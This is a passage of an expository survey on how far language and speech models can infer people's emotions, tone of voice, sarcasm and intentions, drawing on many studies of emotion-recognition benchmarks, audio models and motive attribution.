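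*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first overall among 25 teams. The system used GPT-5 to choose an emotion label for each text, then converted the label into scores. The scores correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for activation. A simpler system built on BERT, an older language model, reached 0.56 and 0.30.

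At a correlation of 0.67, the model's scores account for about 45% of the variation in the workers' valence ratings. This is a good result, but the workers were answering a question about how they felt. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet provides much less evidence of their feelings.

Even a direct answer can mislead. One worker wrote "Happy, Respected, Hopeful, Energy, Active" but gave a valence rating in the middle of the scale, as they did for other entries. A model without the worker's history predicted the highest possible valence, while a model that had seen the worker's earlier texts and ratings correctly predicted the middle.

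But the first model may have been right about the feeling. The position the worker chose is called "Active" in the researchers' version of the rating grid, and the worker may have chosen it because the word seemed to fit, not because the day felt neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Personal history helped predict the rating, which isn't quite the same as knowing how the worker felt. Across all the workers, Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that adding personal history improved the predictions only slightly.

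The competition also asked teams to forecast how a worker's rating would change by the next entry. Predictions from a simple formula using only the previous rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the actual change in valence, and adding the text lowered the correlation to 0.43. This does not show that the words are uninformative. Someone who has just given the lowest rating can only stay there or go up, so the previous rating partly predicts the change regardless of what the person writes. The test also had only 46 cases.

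### How a model arrives at a label

A model can mislabel an emotion because the text contains too little evidence or because the model uses the evidence poorly. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) looked for the second kind of error inside seven open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotion, and had each model choose among anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

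A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts those numbers into "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a mention of losing someone. The researchers found the features that were most active for each emotion, then switched them off one at a time and measured how much the model's score for that emotion changed. This step matters because a feature could be active in every angry text without influencing the answer. They kept the features that mainly affected particular emotions.

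Much of the models' performance depended on a small number of features, about 251 per model on average, or roughly three per emotion in each layer that had any. These features had more influence in the later layers. In one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, switching off an emotion's features changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers in the earliest of these layers and as many as 80% in the final ones.

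The models represented fear with a few features that had strong effects. They represented disgust with more features that had weaker effects and tended to be active together with the features for anger. When the researchers copied the activity of disgust features into the models' processing of texts about other emotions, the models often answered "anger". This matches the models' scores without any help, which averaged an F1 of 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness.

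Shu and colleagues then learned one multiplier to strengthen or weaken each feature, without changing the models' weights. Average F1 rose to 0.68 for disgust and 0.47 for surprise, and macro F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The texts were the same as before, so some of the original errors must have come from the models rather than from ambiguous writing.

The adjusted models were still far from perfect. On two outside datasets, their macro F1 rose by only about 0.05 and 0.06. Some of the gain may have come from learning which label these particular writers tended to prefer. For example, someone who describes a relative's cruelty might feel both anger and disgust but have to report only one. The researchers acknowledge that some of the overlap between anger and disgust inside the models may reflect a real overlap in people's emotions.

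### Averages over many people

Word counts are a poor measure of what one person feels, but they can track a country's mood. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 1.5 billion tweets from users in the United Kingdom with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people, from mid-2019 to mid-2021. The researchers registered their predictions before testing them, first on past data and then on data from the months after registration.

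The share of tweets with sadness words correlated at 0.69 with the share of respondents who said they were sad, and at 0.67 in the later period. For anxiety words and respondents who felt scared, the correlation was 0.78 and then 0.47. Positive words correlated weakly, at 0.30 and then 0.04, but a classifier trained to detect joy reached 0.58 and 0.55. For comparison, Garcia and colleagues note that parallel weekly polls of American voters in the 2020 election correlated with each other at 0.66 on support for Joe Biden.

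Averaging works because much of what makes a single text misleading is peculiar to that text. One person writes "sad" in a joke, and another hides their sadness. If such errors are independent, they tend to cancel out in a large sample, while any change in mood that many people share remains. Suppose that a text's score is the sum of three independent parts: the national mood that week, an error common to all of that week's texts, and everything specific to the one text and its writer. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_m$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_e$, the correlation between the national mood and the average score of $n$ texts is

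$$r_n = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}$$

Suppose the national mood has a variance of 1, the part specific to each text has a variance of 99, and the texts share no error. A single text then has a correlation of 0.10 with the national mood, the average of 100 texts has a correlation of 0.71, and the average of 10,000 texts has a correlation above 0.99.

The common error does not shrink as $n$ grows, so if its variance is also 1, the correlation can never exceed 0.71. The death of a celebrity might cause such an error if millions of people wrote out of politeness that they were sad. Twitter users also differ from the general population, and surveys have errors too. These problems may be why a billion tweets produced correlations of around 0.5 to 0.8 rather than close to 1.

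More data can make a misleading measure look more convincing. In simulations, Kross and colleagues found that emotion words and reported feelings became significantly related with enough observations. But in three of their six models, the relationship went in the wrong direction. For example, more positive words accompanied less positive feeling.

Some tweets may also help to measure a country's mood without revealing the writer's. Garcia and colleagues found that tweets with sadness words were 75% more likely to refer to a third person than tweets without them. A tweet such as "my sister is terrified about her exam" is evidence of fear in the population, but not necessarily in the writer. It can help a national count, but a system that scores individual users would attribute the fear to the wrong person.

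Averaging many texts by one writer should reduce chance errors, but it can't correct for a habit, such as the service worker's cheerful words alongside middling ratings. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* found that the average share of emotion words in people's Facebook posts had no significant relation to how depressed they rated themselves. Larger swings in negative words between successive posts were associated with more severe symptoms, but with only 29 Facebook users, this finding is more a lead for further research than a usable test.

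A company could therefore have good evidence that its customers became less happy after a price rise, but not enough to identify the unhappy ones. Averaging removes the differences between customers, which a chatbot would need to know to respond to one of them.

### What emotional intelligence tests measure

*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) used standardised psychological tests and found that large language models consistently outscored people, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel), but scored lower than people on affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Yet when models judge the emotions in ordinary posts, they agree poorly with the people who wrote them.

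The explanation lies largely in who supplies the correct answers. Many tests of emotional intelligence describe a fictional character in a situation and ask what the character would feel, or what would help. Nobody can ask the character, so test designers take the correct answer from experts, a theory or the most common response. A high score shows that a model can match situations with the emotions people associate with them. This is useful, but inferring what a stranger feels also requires some idea of whether the stranger is reacting typically and whether their words are sincere. A model that sorts emotions into sharp categories may even have an advantage on questions written to have one clear answer.

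*Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes EmoScene, a benchmark of 4,731 scenarios written by GPT-4o. Three English instructors marked which of eight emotions the main character felt in each. In one scenario, Pamela finds an old photograph of herself with Jason. Her heart skips a beat, her palms become clammy, and she chuckles and sends him the picture. The answer key gives joy, surprise and trust. A reader who thinks Pamela is also a little afraid of how Jason will respond would have that answer marked wrong, but only because at least two of the three instructors disagreed.

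The instructors often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, averaged 0.43. Trust was the most common emotion in the key and the hardest to label consistently.

When observers label texts by real people, the answer key records the emotion most observers perceived, which may differ from what the writer felt. Suppose the observers' label matches the writer's own for 50% of texts, and a model's label matches the observers' for 90%. The model could then match the writers' labels for anywhere from 40% to 60% of texts. It would match 40% if the observers were right every time the model disagreed with them, and 60% if the model was right every time. The 90% score doesn't show where in this range the model falls, and a model that scored lower might identify the writers' emotions more accurately.

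Expert judges don't solve this problem if they are asked what is plausible. In part of *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three emotion experts saw posts with two labels, one from GPT-4o and one disclosed by the writer, and chose the label that seemed to fit better. Suppose someone writes that they have lost their job and discloses that they felt relieved, but GPT-4o labels the post "fear". An expert might reasonably find "fear" more plausible, and the model would then win the comparison because it made the same mistake about the writer that most readers would make.

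## What tone of voice adds

Most of the readers in these studies had only the words. A colleague who hears someone say "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight" also hears whether the voice is bright, flat or strained. Tone clearly helps a listener or a model describe how the person sounds, but there is weaker evidence that it reveals what the person feels. Many voice models also make little use of tone.

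### From sound to scores

Speakers vary their pitch, loudness, pace (including pauses) and voice quality, such as breathiness, creak and strain. A transcript loses nearly all of this. It doesn't show, for example, which word the speaker stressed, and "I'll redo the whole report *myself*" is more of a reproach than "I'll redo the whole report *tonight*". In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), models that read only the text judged the emphasis on each word with at most 68.8% accuracy on a three-way test. Models that received the speech did 16.5 points better. When two people read the same text aloud, a speech model's answers agreed far more often with the reader it heard than with the other.

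Activation is generally easier to hear than valence. People who are stirred up tend to speak louder, higher and faster whether they are delighted or furious, so a listener may need the words to tell which.

To turn a recording into scores, researchers use a speech encoder, a neural network that converts sound into lists of numbers. El-Tawil and colleagues used one called WavLM, which had already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. Its first layers summarise short slices of the sound. Later layers adjust each summary using the others. For example, a rise in pitch can count for more in a voice that is otherwise level. The researchers averaged the summaries over the whole clip and passed the result to two small output layers, which produce one number for activation and one for valence.

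They then trained the output layers and WavLM's last three layers to bring these numbers as close as possible to listeners' ratings, as measured by CCC. The network learned without hand-written rules, such as one that loud speech means high activation, and could use any pattern in the recording that predicted the ratings, possibly including the words.

### How speakers sounded and how they felt

The training data came from MSP-Podcast, a collection of 151,654 clips of unscripted podcast speech with observer labels. El-Tawil and colleagues tested the trained model on two other collections whose speakers had also rated themselves. In MuSE, people talked for about two minutes without a script and rated their activation and valence straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and later rated short clips of themselves. For comparison, the researchers trained text models on the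 podcast transcripts. The CCCs for WavLM and for one of the text models, Longformer, were:

| Recordings and scale | Model | Against observers | Against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | WavLM (audio) | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| | Longformer (text) | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| MuSE, valence | WavLM (audio) | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| | Longformer (text) | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | WavLM (audio) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
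| | Longformer (text) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | WavLM (audio) | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| | Longformer (text) | 0.41 | 0.39 |

On the unscripted MuSE recordings, the audio model predicted fairly well how stirred up a speaker sounded to observers, but its scores had almost no relation to how stirred up the speakers said they were. Predictions matched the speakers' own reports better for valence (how positive or negative they felt), especially in the text models. The chatbot model gpt-oss-20B, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.34 on valence from the transcripts.

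The two columns are not quite comparable for MuSE, because observers rated clips of about 12 seconds while speakers gave one rating for a whole monologue. But averaging the audio model's activation scores over each monologue didn't help (−0.04). The observers' average activation ratings matched the speakers' own no better (CCC of −0.18), although their valence ratings reached 0.35. The model had learned only how people sound to strangers, because that is what its labels recorded. A speaker might talk energetically for the sake of the recording while feeling calm.

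Some of the gap may come from hearing clips out of context. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that observers who heard the MuSE clips in context gave ratings closer to the speakers' own than observers who heard them in random order. El-Tawil and colleagues tested audio and text models only separately, so their results don't show how much the voice adds for a listener who already understands the words.

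### When the subject matters to the speaker

The study's most encouraging result is that gpt-oss-20B predicted valence better when what people said seemed to matter more to them. The researchers had the model score each sample from 1 to 5 for its personal significance to the speaker, based on such things as whether it described something real or hypothetical. On MuSE, the model's valence predictions had a CCC with speakers' ratings of 0.8 at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but near zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, the corresponding figures were 0.7, 0.65 and about 0.25.

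This fits appraisal theory, but it is more informative about words than about tone. The text models predicted valence better than WavLM at each level of significance, and the researchers left activation out of this analysis because the predictions were too unreliable.

The model that made the best predictions also supplied the significance scores, so it may have given high scores to the passages that were easiest for it to interpret. El-Tawil and colleagues checked a random tenth of the scores for obvious errors and suggest that experts do the scoring in future work.

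There is also a statistical reason for caution. People may feel especially good or especially bad about the things that matter to them, which would spread their ratings out, and CCC rises with the spread even if a model's errors stay the same size. Suppose the model's score equals the speaker's rating plus an independent error that averages zero. With standard deviations of $\sigma_s$ for the ratings and $\sigma_e$ for the errors,

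$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\sigma_s^2}{2\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the errors are twice as spread out as the ratings, the CCC is 0.33. Doubling the spread of the ratings while the errors stay the same raises it to 0.67. The researchers report that significance had almost no correlation with valence on MuSE (0.01). This doesn't rule the explanation out, because the correlation would also be near zero if very happy and very unhappy stories both scored high for significance.

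### Why acted speech looks easier

Speakers and observers agreed far better in IEMOCAP, with a CCC of 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But IEMOCAP's speakers were actors, who try to make an emotion audible, while people in ordinary conversation often don't, or try to hide it. Observers therefore agree with one another more easily about acted emotion, at least for activation. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports agreement among observers as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha for activation was 0.68 in IEMOCAP and 0.27 in MSP-Podcast, but for valence it was about equal, at 0.30 and 0.33.

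The IEMOCAP speakers were actors who rated themselves after re-watching their recordings, so one who had felt bored while shouting might well have rated the shouting instead of the boredom. MuSE involved neither acting nor re-watching, so comparing the two datasets can't show how much each contributes to the agreement.

Acted speech can also be poor training material. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained the audio model further on the IEMOCAP actors' self-ratings, its CCC for self-rated valence on MuSE fell from 0.26 to 0.04.

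Real phone calls are also harder than acted speech. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, tested whether models could detect frustration in calls between eye patients and an automated clinical agent. Accuracy was about 8 points lower than on acted IEMOCAP clips of similar length. Telephone sound quality was probably not the cause, because reducing the acted clips to that quality barely changed the results. The patients also spoke more briefly than the actors, with about 59% of their turns one or two words long, compared with 13% in the full IEMOCAP collection.

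### When the words and the voice conflict

Chatbots that accept speech directly are often called audio language models. A speech encoder processes the recording, and a projector converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can use. Such a model could in principle detect that someone sounds furious when they say "Fine", but in tests it often fails to.

In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) tested four models on synthetic speech in which the words conveyed one emotion and the voice another. The models relied mostly on the words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) included recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 34.9%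 of the emotions from the audio, where random guessing would give 12.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% from the audio alone but only 19.8% when it also received the transcript, perhaps because the neutral words outweighed the tone of voice. On sarcastic speech, all five models scored between 35% and 39% from the audio, no better than always choosing the most common emotion.

Conflict between words and tone also causes errors when nobody has staged it. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, scored the words of each clip with an emotion dictionary and the voice with a speech encoder, then measured the gap between the scores. In acted sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and unscripted video monologues, a larger gap made a model hearing the audio more likely to choose the wrong emotion.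 Yet on the acted sentences, simple classifiers trained on the same scores did, if anything, slightly better when the gap was larger. The mismatch can be informative, as it is in sarcasm, but the audio language models did not use it. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) found that classifiers built on dedicated speech encoders also lost accuracy when tone and words conflicted.

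The information about tone usually gets into the model. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. A simple classifier could identify the style from the encoder's internal numbers 82% to 85% of the time. Three full models asked to describe the tone were right only 20% to 54% of the time. One model labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni responded much more to the voice and recognised 94% of whispers, but only 30% of sad speech and 4% of confused speech.

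Language models can use information in a recording that its transcript leaves out, and training can increase how much they use. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) measured how much more accurate models were with an original recording than with a synthetic voice reading its transcript. On questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or gender, 19 open models gained 9.8 points on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 27.7. Extra training of a few layers raised Qwen2.5-Omni's gain from 18.3 points to 30.3. These questions cover much besides emotion, so the figures don't measure how well any of the models recognizes anger or sadness.

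### False alarms from the voice

A model that pays more attention to the voice may still misjudge it. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tested whether models could tell from recordings of neutral sentences if the speaker was in pain. They all performed at chance. Most answered "no pain" nearly every time, but gpt-realtime, a voice model from OpenAI, answered "pain" for 85% of the clips from speakers who were not in pain. A voice assistant with that bias would tell healthy people that they sound unwell.

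The patients' calls show more clearly the trade-off between catching frustration and avoiding false alarms. Two patients answered a question with the same words, "Some of the time", and listeners heard frustration in only one of them. In 30 calls, listeners heard frustration in 39 one-word answers. Each of five models flagged only three or four of these from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 when given the audio and told to attend to the delivery, but it also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word answers that were not frustrated, so only 23 of its 100 flags were right. With a prompt that didn't mention delivery, it found only four. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, found only four even with the instruction.

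A one-word answer typically lasts half a second, which leaves little sound to analyze. Michael and colleagues found that none of 88 standard acoustic measurements reached a reliability of 0.70 at that length. In the six calls that three annotators labelled, all three still agreed on 75% of the one-word answers, nearly as often as on long ones, although they could listen to the surrounding conversation and the models could not. Nobody asked the patients whether they were frustrated, so the labels again record perceived emotion. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the agent.

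### Hearing distress and acting on it

Some systems recognise an emotion in the voice but don't act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who said everything was fine while crying. Every system ended the call as routine in all five runs. In another, a frightened bank customer authorised a transfer of $8,400, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs.

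Three of the four systems usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened. Instructing them not to rely on words alone when the tone suggested danger had mixed effects. They escalated 15 of the 20 frightened transfers but kept only one of the 20 crying callers on the line. The study used synthetic voices and only three scenarios, but the five people who checked the recordings heard the intended emotion in every emotional clip.

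Mangla (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, with 183 scenarios and 28 systems. In each scenario, the caller's words stay the same while the sound changes, and the correct action usually changes too. A system passes if the change in sound affects its actions more than it affects those of a pipeline that only reads a transcript. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 passed, including only one of the seven live voice agents.

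When the four leading systems recognised acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they still followed the words in 6% of cases, compared with 52% when they recognised a quieter state, such as confusion or resignation. They acted on emotion mainly when their instructions stated what to do about it. Without such a rule, hearing the emotion made no detectable difference to their actions. Some of their apparent failure to notice emotion may therefore come from a lack of guidance about when a tone of voice should override a request.

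It isn't always clear that tone of voice should change what a system does. In one scenario, a sobbing caller offers to pay forty dollars towards a debt, and the answer key requires the system to start a hardship review instead of taking the payment. Many people would want that, but a caller who had decided to pay might resent an agent that refused because of how they sounded. Human volunteers played through some of the same calls after being told that the voice decides the right move. When the voice called for protection, they followed the words less often than the leading systems did (18% against 34%), but they also took protective action on 21% of ordinary calls. The voices were mostly synthetic here too, though synthetic speech can still convey emotion. In *Hear2Act* (2026), a similar benchmark, people identified the intended state from synthetic speech with 92% accuracy.

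### Assistants that adapt to tone

Voice assistants increasingly receive the user's audio rather than just a transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. Information could be lost between these steps. Later versions process audio within a single model, and GPT‑Live can listen and speak at the same time. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, though dictation gives the chatbot only text. In the announcement, OpenAI discusses pauses and interruptions more than mood, but says it will monitor whether users come to rely on the system emotionally.

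Google is more explicit about emotion. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, developers can enable a feature called "affective dialog" in its live voice service. The feature adapts the style and tone of a response to match the user's expression, according to the *Gemini Live API overview*. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reported that a more "adaptive and expressive" voice was reaching iPhone and Android users, probably based on the Gemini 2.5 native audio model. A live version of that model was the only live agent to pass Mangla's test.

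Adapting to a user's tone requires less knowledge than describing the user's feelings. To slow down and soften its voice for someone who sounds upset, an assistant needs only to judge how the person sounds, which is what models trained on observer labels learn to predict. An assistant that says "You're upset", or records that the user is upset, makes a claim about what the user feels. The MuSE results give weak support for such claims about valence and almost none for claims about activation. In the EU, inferring emotion from someone's voice may also face legal limits that don't apply to making the same inference from text.

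## What a speaker means and why they said it

Listeners infer intentions as well as emotions. The colleague who receives "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight" has to work out what the writer wants them to understand, and may wonder what the writer hopes to achieve. A model has to infer intentions even if it never comments on a user's feelings, because it can't answer a request without deciding what the user is asking for.

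### Why every request requires an inference

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of speaker meaning in his 1957 article "Meaning". He separated it from the sense in which spots mean measles, or a trembling voice means fear, whether or not anyone intends them to. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend:

1. the utterance to produce some response in the listener, such as a belief or an action
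2. the listener to recognise that intention
3. this recognition to be part of the listener's reason for responding.

Suppose a host wants his guests to go home. If he secretly sets the clock forward, they may leave, but he hasn't told them anything, because the trick works only if they don't recognise his intention. If he says "It's getting late", he relies on them to recognise that he wants them to leave.

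"Can you open the file?" is literally a question about an ability, and "Yes" answers it completely. In "Logic and Conversation", published in 1975, Grice explained that listeners get past the literal meaning by assuming that the speaker is cooperating in the conversation, so that each remark has some relevant point. A user who has just uploaded a file and wants a summary has little reason to be curious about the chatbot's abilities, so the question is almost certainly a request. But if the user has been complaining that nobody can load a file from 1997, the same words may be a real question, so even taking them literally involves a judgment about what the user intends.

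Even when a request is worded bluntly, a model has to infer what the user intends. If a user writes "Open the file," the model has to work out which file they mean. If the same sentence appears in a manual that the user wants translated into French, the model has to recognize that the user isn't asking it to open a file.

A model that responds to "Can you open this file?" by opening it treats the user as wanting the file opened, and so attributes an intention to them. This is true even if the model relies on a fixed formula, since "Can you...?" is so common in requests. People and models may well handle most cases this way, though the formula supplies only a default, which context can override. A rule against attributing any intention to users would therefore leave a model unable to help them.

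### One sentence, many motives

Once the model has opened the file, it has understood the request, but it still doesn't know why the user made it. The user may need a figure from the file, or want to check that the upload worked, or hope to find a colleague's mistake and show it to their boss. For two possible motives $M_1$ and $M_2$ and an utterance $u$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid u)}{p(M_2 \mid u)} = \frac{p(u \mid M_1)}{p(u \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

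The first fraction on the right compares how likely people with each motive are to say this sentence. If someone who needs a figure and someone looking for a mistake are equally likely to say it, the fraction equals 1 and the sentence doesn't change the odds. Any conclusion about the motive must then come from other evidence or from the reader's assumptions.

Communicative intentions are easier to infer than further purposes because speakers choose words that make these intentions recognisable. A user who wants a different file opened will usually say something different, and has a strong reason to correct the model if it misunderstands. Speakers seldom need the listener to recognise a further purpose, and some purposes succeed only if the listener doesn't. For example, a user who wants a file opened in order to expose a colleague can get it opened whether or not the model recognises that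 purpose.

A model sometimes has to guess why someone is asking a question to be useful. In an example familiar to programmers, someone asks how to extract the last three characters of a filename. They probably want the file's extension, in which case a correct answer to the literal question will fail for longer extensions such as ".jpeg". A wrong guess does little harm here, since the model can answer the question and mention the alternative. It is more serious when the supposed motive reflects badly on someone, such as when a model suspects that they are preparing to cause harm.

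### Sarcasm in writing

Readers can miss even a communicative intention, because a writer may know exactly what they mean but give the reader too little to recognise it by. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments and found that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by email. In two of the experiments, they traced this overconfidence to the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. A writer who intends a remark as a joke "hears" it in a joking tone, but the reader gets only the words.

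*Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (Riordan and Trichtinger, 2016) reports three experiments on emotion in email, in which both writers and readers were more confident than their accuracy justified. Readers often take a friendly joke for open hostility, or a caustic remark for praise. *You're Joking*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, gives the example "Well, that meeting was a really fantastic use of my time." If both sides feel sure, neither has a reason to ask, and the misunderstanding can persist.

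To find out how often readers miss sarcasm, researchers need to know what the writer intended. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted, and had them explain the sarcastic one and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. After quality checks, this gave 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the author had berated them and accused them of lying about a flight to Singapore. Without that explanation, a stranger could easily take the thanks as sincere.

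Three other people labelled the tweets, and their majority label matched the tweet authors' own labels with an F1 of 0.62. Sarcasm detectors of the time, which had scored up to 0.87 on older datasets, scored at most 0.36 on this one. About one tweet in six was sarcastic, so a program that labelled every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.30. Today's language models may do better than these older detectors, but the human result suggests that the words of a tweet often aren't enough to tell whether its author is being sarcastic.

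The older datasets were easier partly because of how researchers had built them. Some used hashtags such as #sarcasm as labels, while others used readers' judgements, and the two can differ widely. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), the same two researchers looked at 407 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag, 217 of which readers had judged not sarcastic. Hashtags aren't perfect evidence of intention either, since someone might write "#sarcasm annoys me!" and mean it.

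The researchers also tested whether a person's earlier tweets could predict sarcasm. On a large collection of tweets labelled by hashtag, a model given only the author's history reached an F1 of 0.92, while a model given only the tweet being classified reached 0.86. Some people are habitually sarcastic, or at least often use the hashtag, and a friend who knows this can recognize their sarcasm more easily than a stranger can.

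On a smaller collection labelled by readers, the best history-only model scored 0.55, but 0.83 when the researchers relabelled the same tweets by hashtag. Oprea and Magdy conclude that history predicts what authors intend better than what readers perceive. The higher score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because relabelling also made sarcasm far more common in the data. If the scores are for the sarcastic class, calling every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.43 before the change and 0.73 after. The test set also had only 62 tweets.

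Recent systems try to model the reasoning behind sarcasm explicitly. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, start from a mismatch between what the words literally express and what the situation would normally call for. For a text $u$, let $M(u)$ be how positive its literal meaning is, from −1 to 1. Let $C(u)$ be the situation behind it, and let $E(C(u))$ be how positively people would be expected to judge that situation. The text counts as sarcastic if

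$$\operatorname{sgn} M(u) \neq \operatorname{sgn} E(C(u))$$

where values within 0.05 of zero count as neutral. Separate language-model agents estimate these quantities, and another scores how far the speaker seems to intend sarcasm. A simple statistical model then turns the size of the mismatch, whether the two signs differ, and the intention score into a probability.

This works well for the remark about the meeting, because the words are positive and most people dislike pointless meetings, so the two conflict. But the system has to infer the situation from the text alone. Given the tweet about the book signing, it would probably infer a pleasant signing and find no mismatch, because the tweet omits a fact that its author knew.

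Large language models do moderately well at detecting sarcasm that observers have labelled. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.67 on MUStARD++, a collection of dialogue from television comedies. Everyday sarcasm may be harder to detect, because sitcom writers want the audience to get the joke. For *Sarc7* (2025), trained readers sorted 690 sarcastic sitcom lines into seven types and had the most trouble labelling the brooding, deadpan and polite types consistently. Polite sarcasm is a natural way to express resentment in a written message to a colleague.

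### Assuming the worst

Some readers are more likely than others to see ill will in an ambiguous message. Psychologists call this hostile attribution bias, which *The impact of self-control on aggressive behavior* defines as a tendency to see other people's motives as intentionally harmful in ambiguous situations. Researchers usually measure it in children with short stories. In the version described in *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support*, children hear six stories about minor provocations and choose an explanation for each. For example, they might decide whether a ball hit them because it slipped or because the other student was being mean. Their score is the share of hostile explanations they choose.

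Most young children give others the benefit of the doubt. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, researchers told children about incidents such as a spoiled drawing or a stolen toy and asked why the other child had done it. About 58% of the answers described an accident and 15% described deliberate harm. People who are more inclined to see hostile intent in others tend to respond more aggressively when they feel provoked, according to *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity*.

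These stories have no correct answer because the other child doesn't exist, so the score measures a tendency to choose hostile explanations, not an error rate. A child whose classmates pick on them might have good reason to choose those explanations.

The bias seems to matter most when people have few other cues. In *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, adolescents heard comments from peers in different tones of voice. The more aggressive ones inferred more hostility from ambiguous comments in a neutral tone, but not from positive comments in a mismatched tone. The researchers suggest that these adolescents fill gaps in the information with their own negative expectations. A short text message combines ambiguous words with no tone of voice, so it probably leaves many gaps for readers to fill this way.

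Language models may also err in the other direction, by attributing too little malice. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave people and models a story in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. People and models then rated twelve statements about his motives on a six-point scale. When he reported the fraud, four recent Claude models rated his wish to harm or humiliate others lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, showed the same pattern.

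The difference was greater without a list of motives. In a similar story, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that his colleagues have misled customers. Of the 201 people who explained his behaviour in their own words, between 8.5% and 16.3% mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, depending on what Stephan did. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, it was 7% or below.

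Training might have taught the model to detect malice without reporting it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a motive from the model's internal numbers, and compared their output with the model's own ratings. For hostile and selfish motives, the internal signal was about as weak as the ratings, so they found no sign of concealment. For duty and concern for others, the model's ratings of Dr Bauer were higher than the internal signal. A probe can miss information that the model stores in another form, and the researchers could probe only Gemma.

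None of this shows that the models were less accurate than people, because Dr Bauer and Stephan are fictional and nobody can say what their motives were. The models weren't always charitable either. When Stephan stayed silent, Gemma attributed self-interest to him in every answer, while people did so in 81% of theirs.

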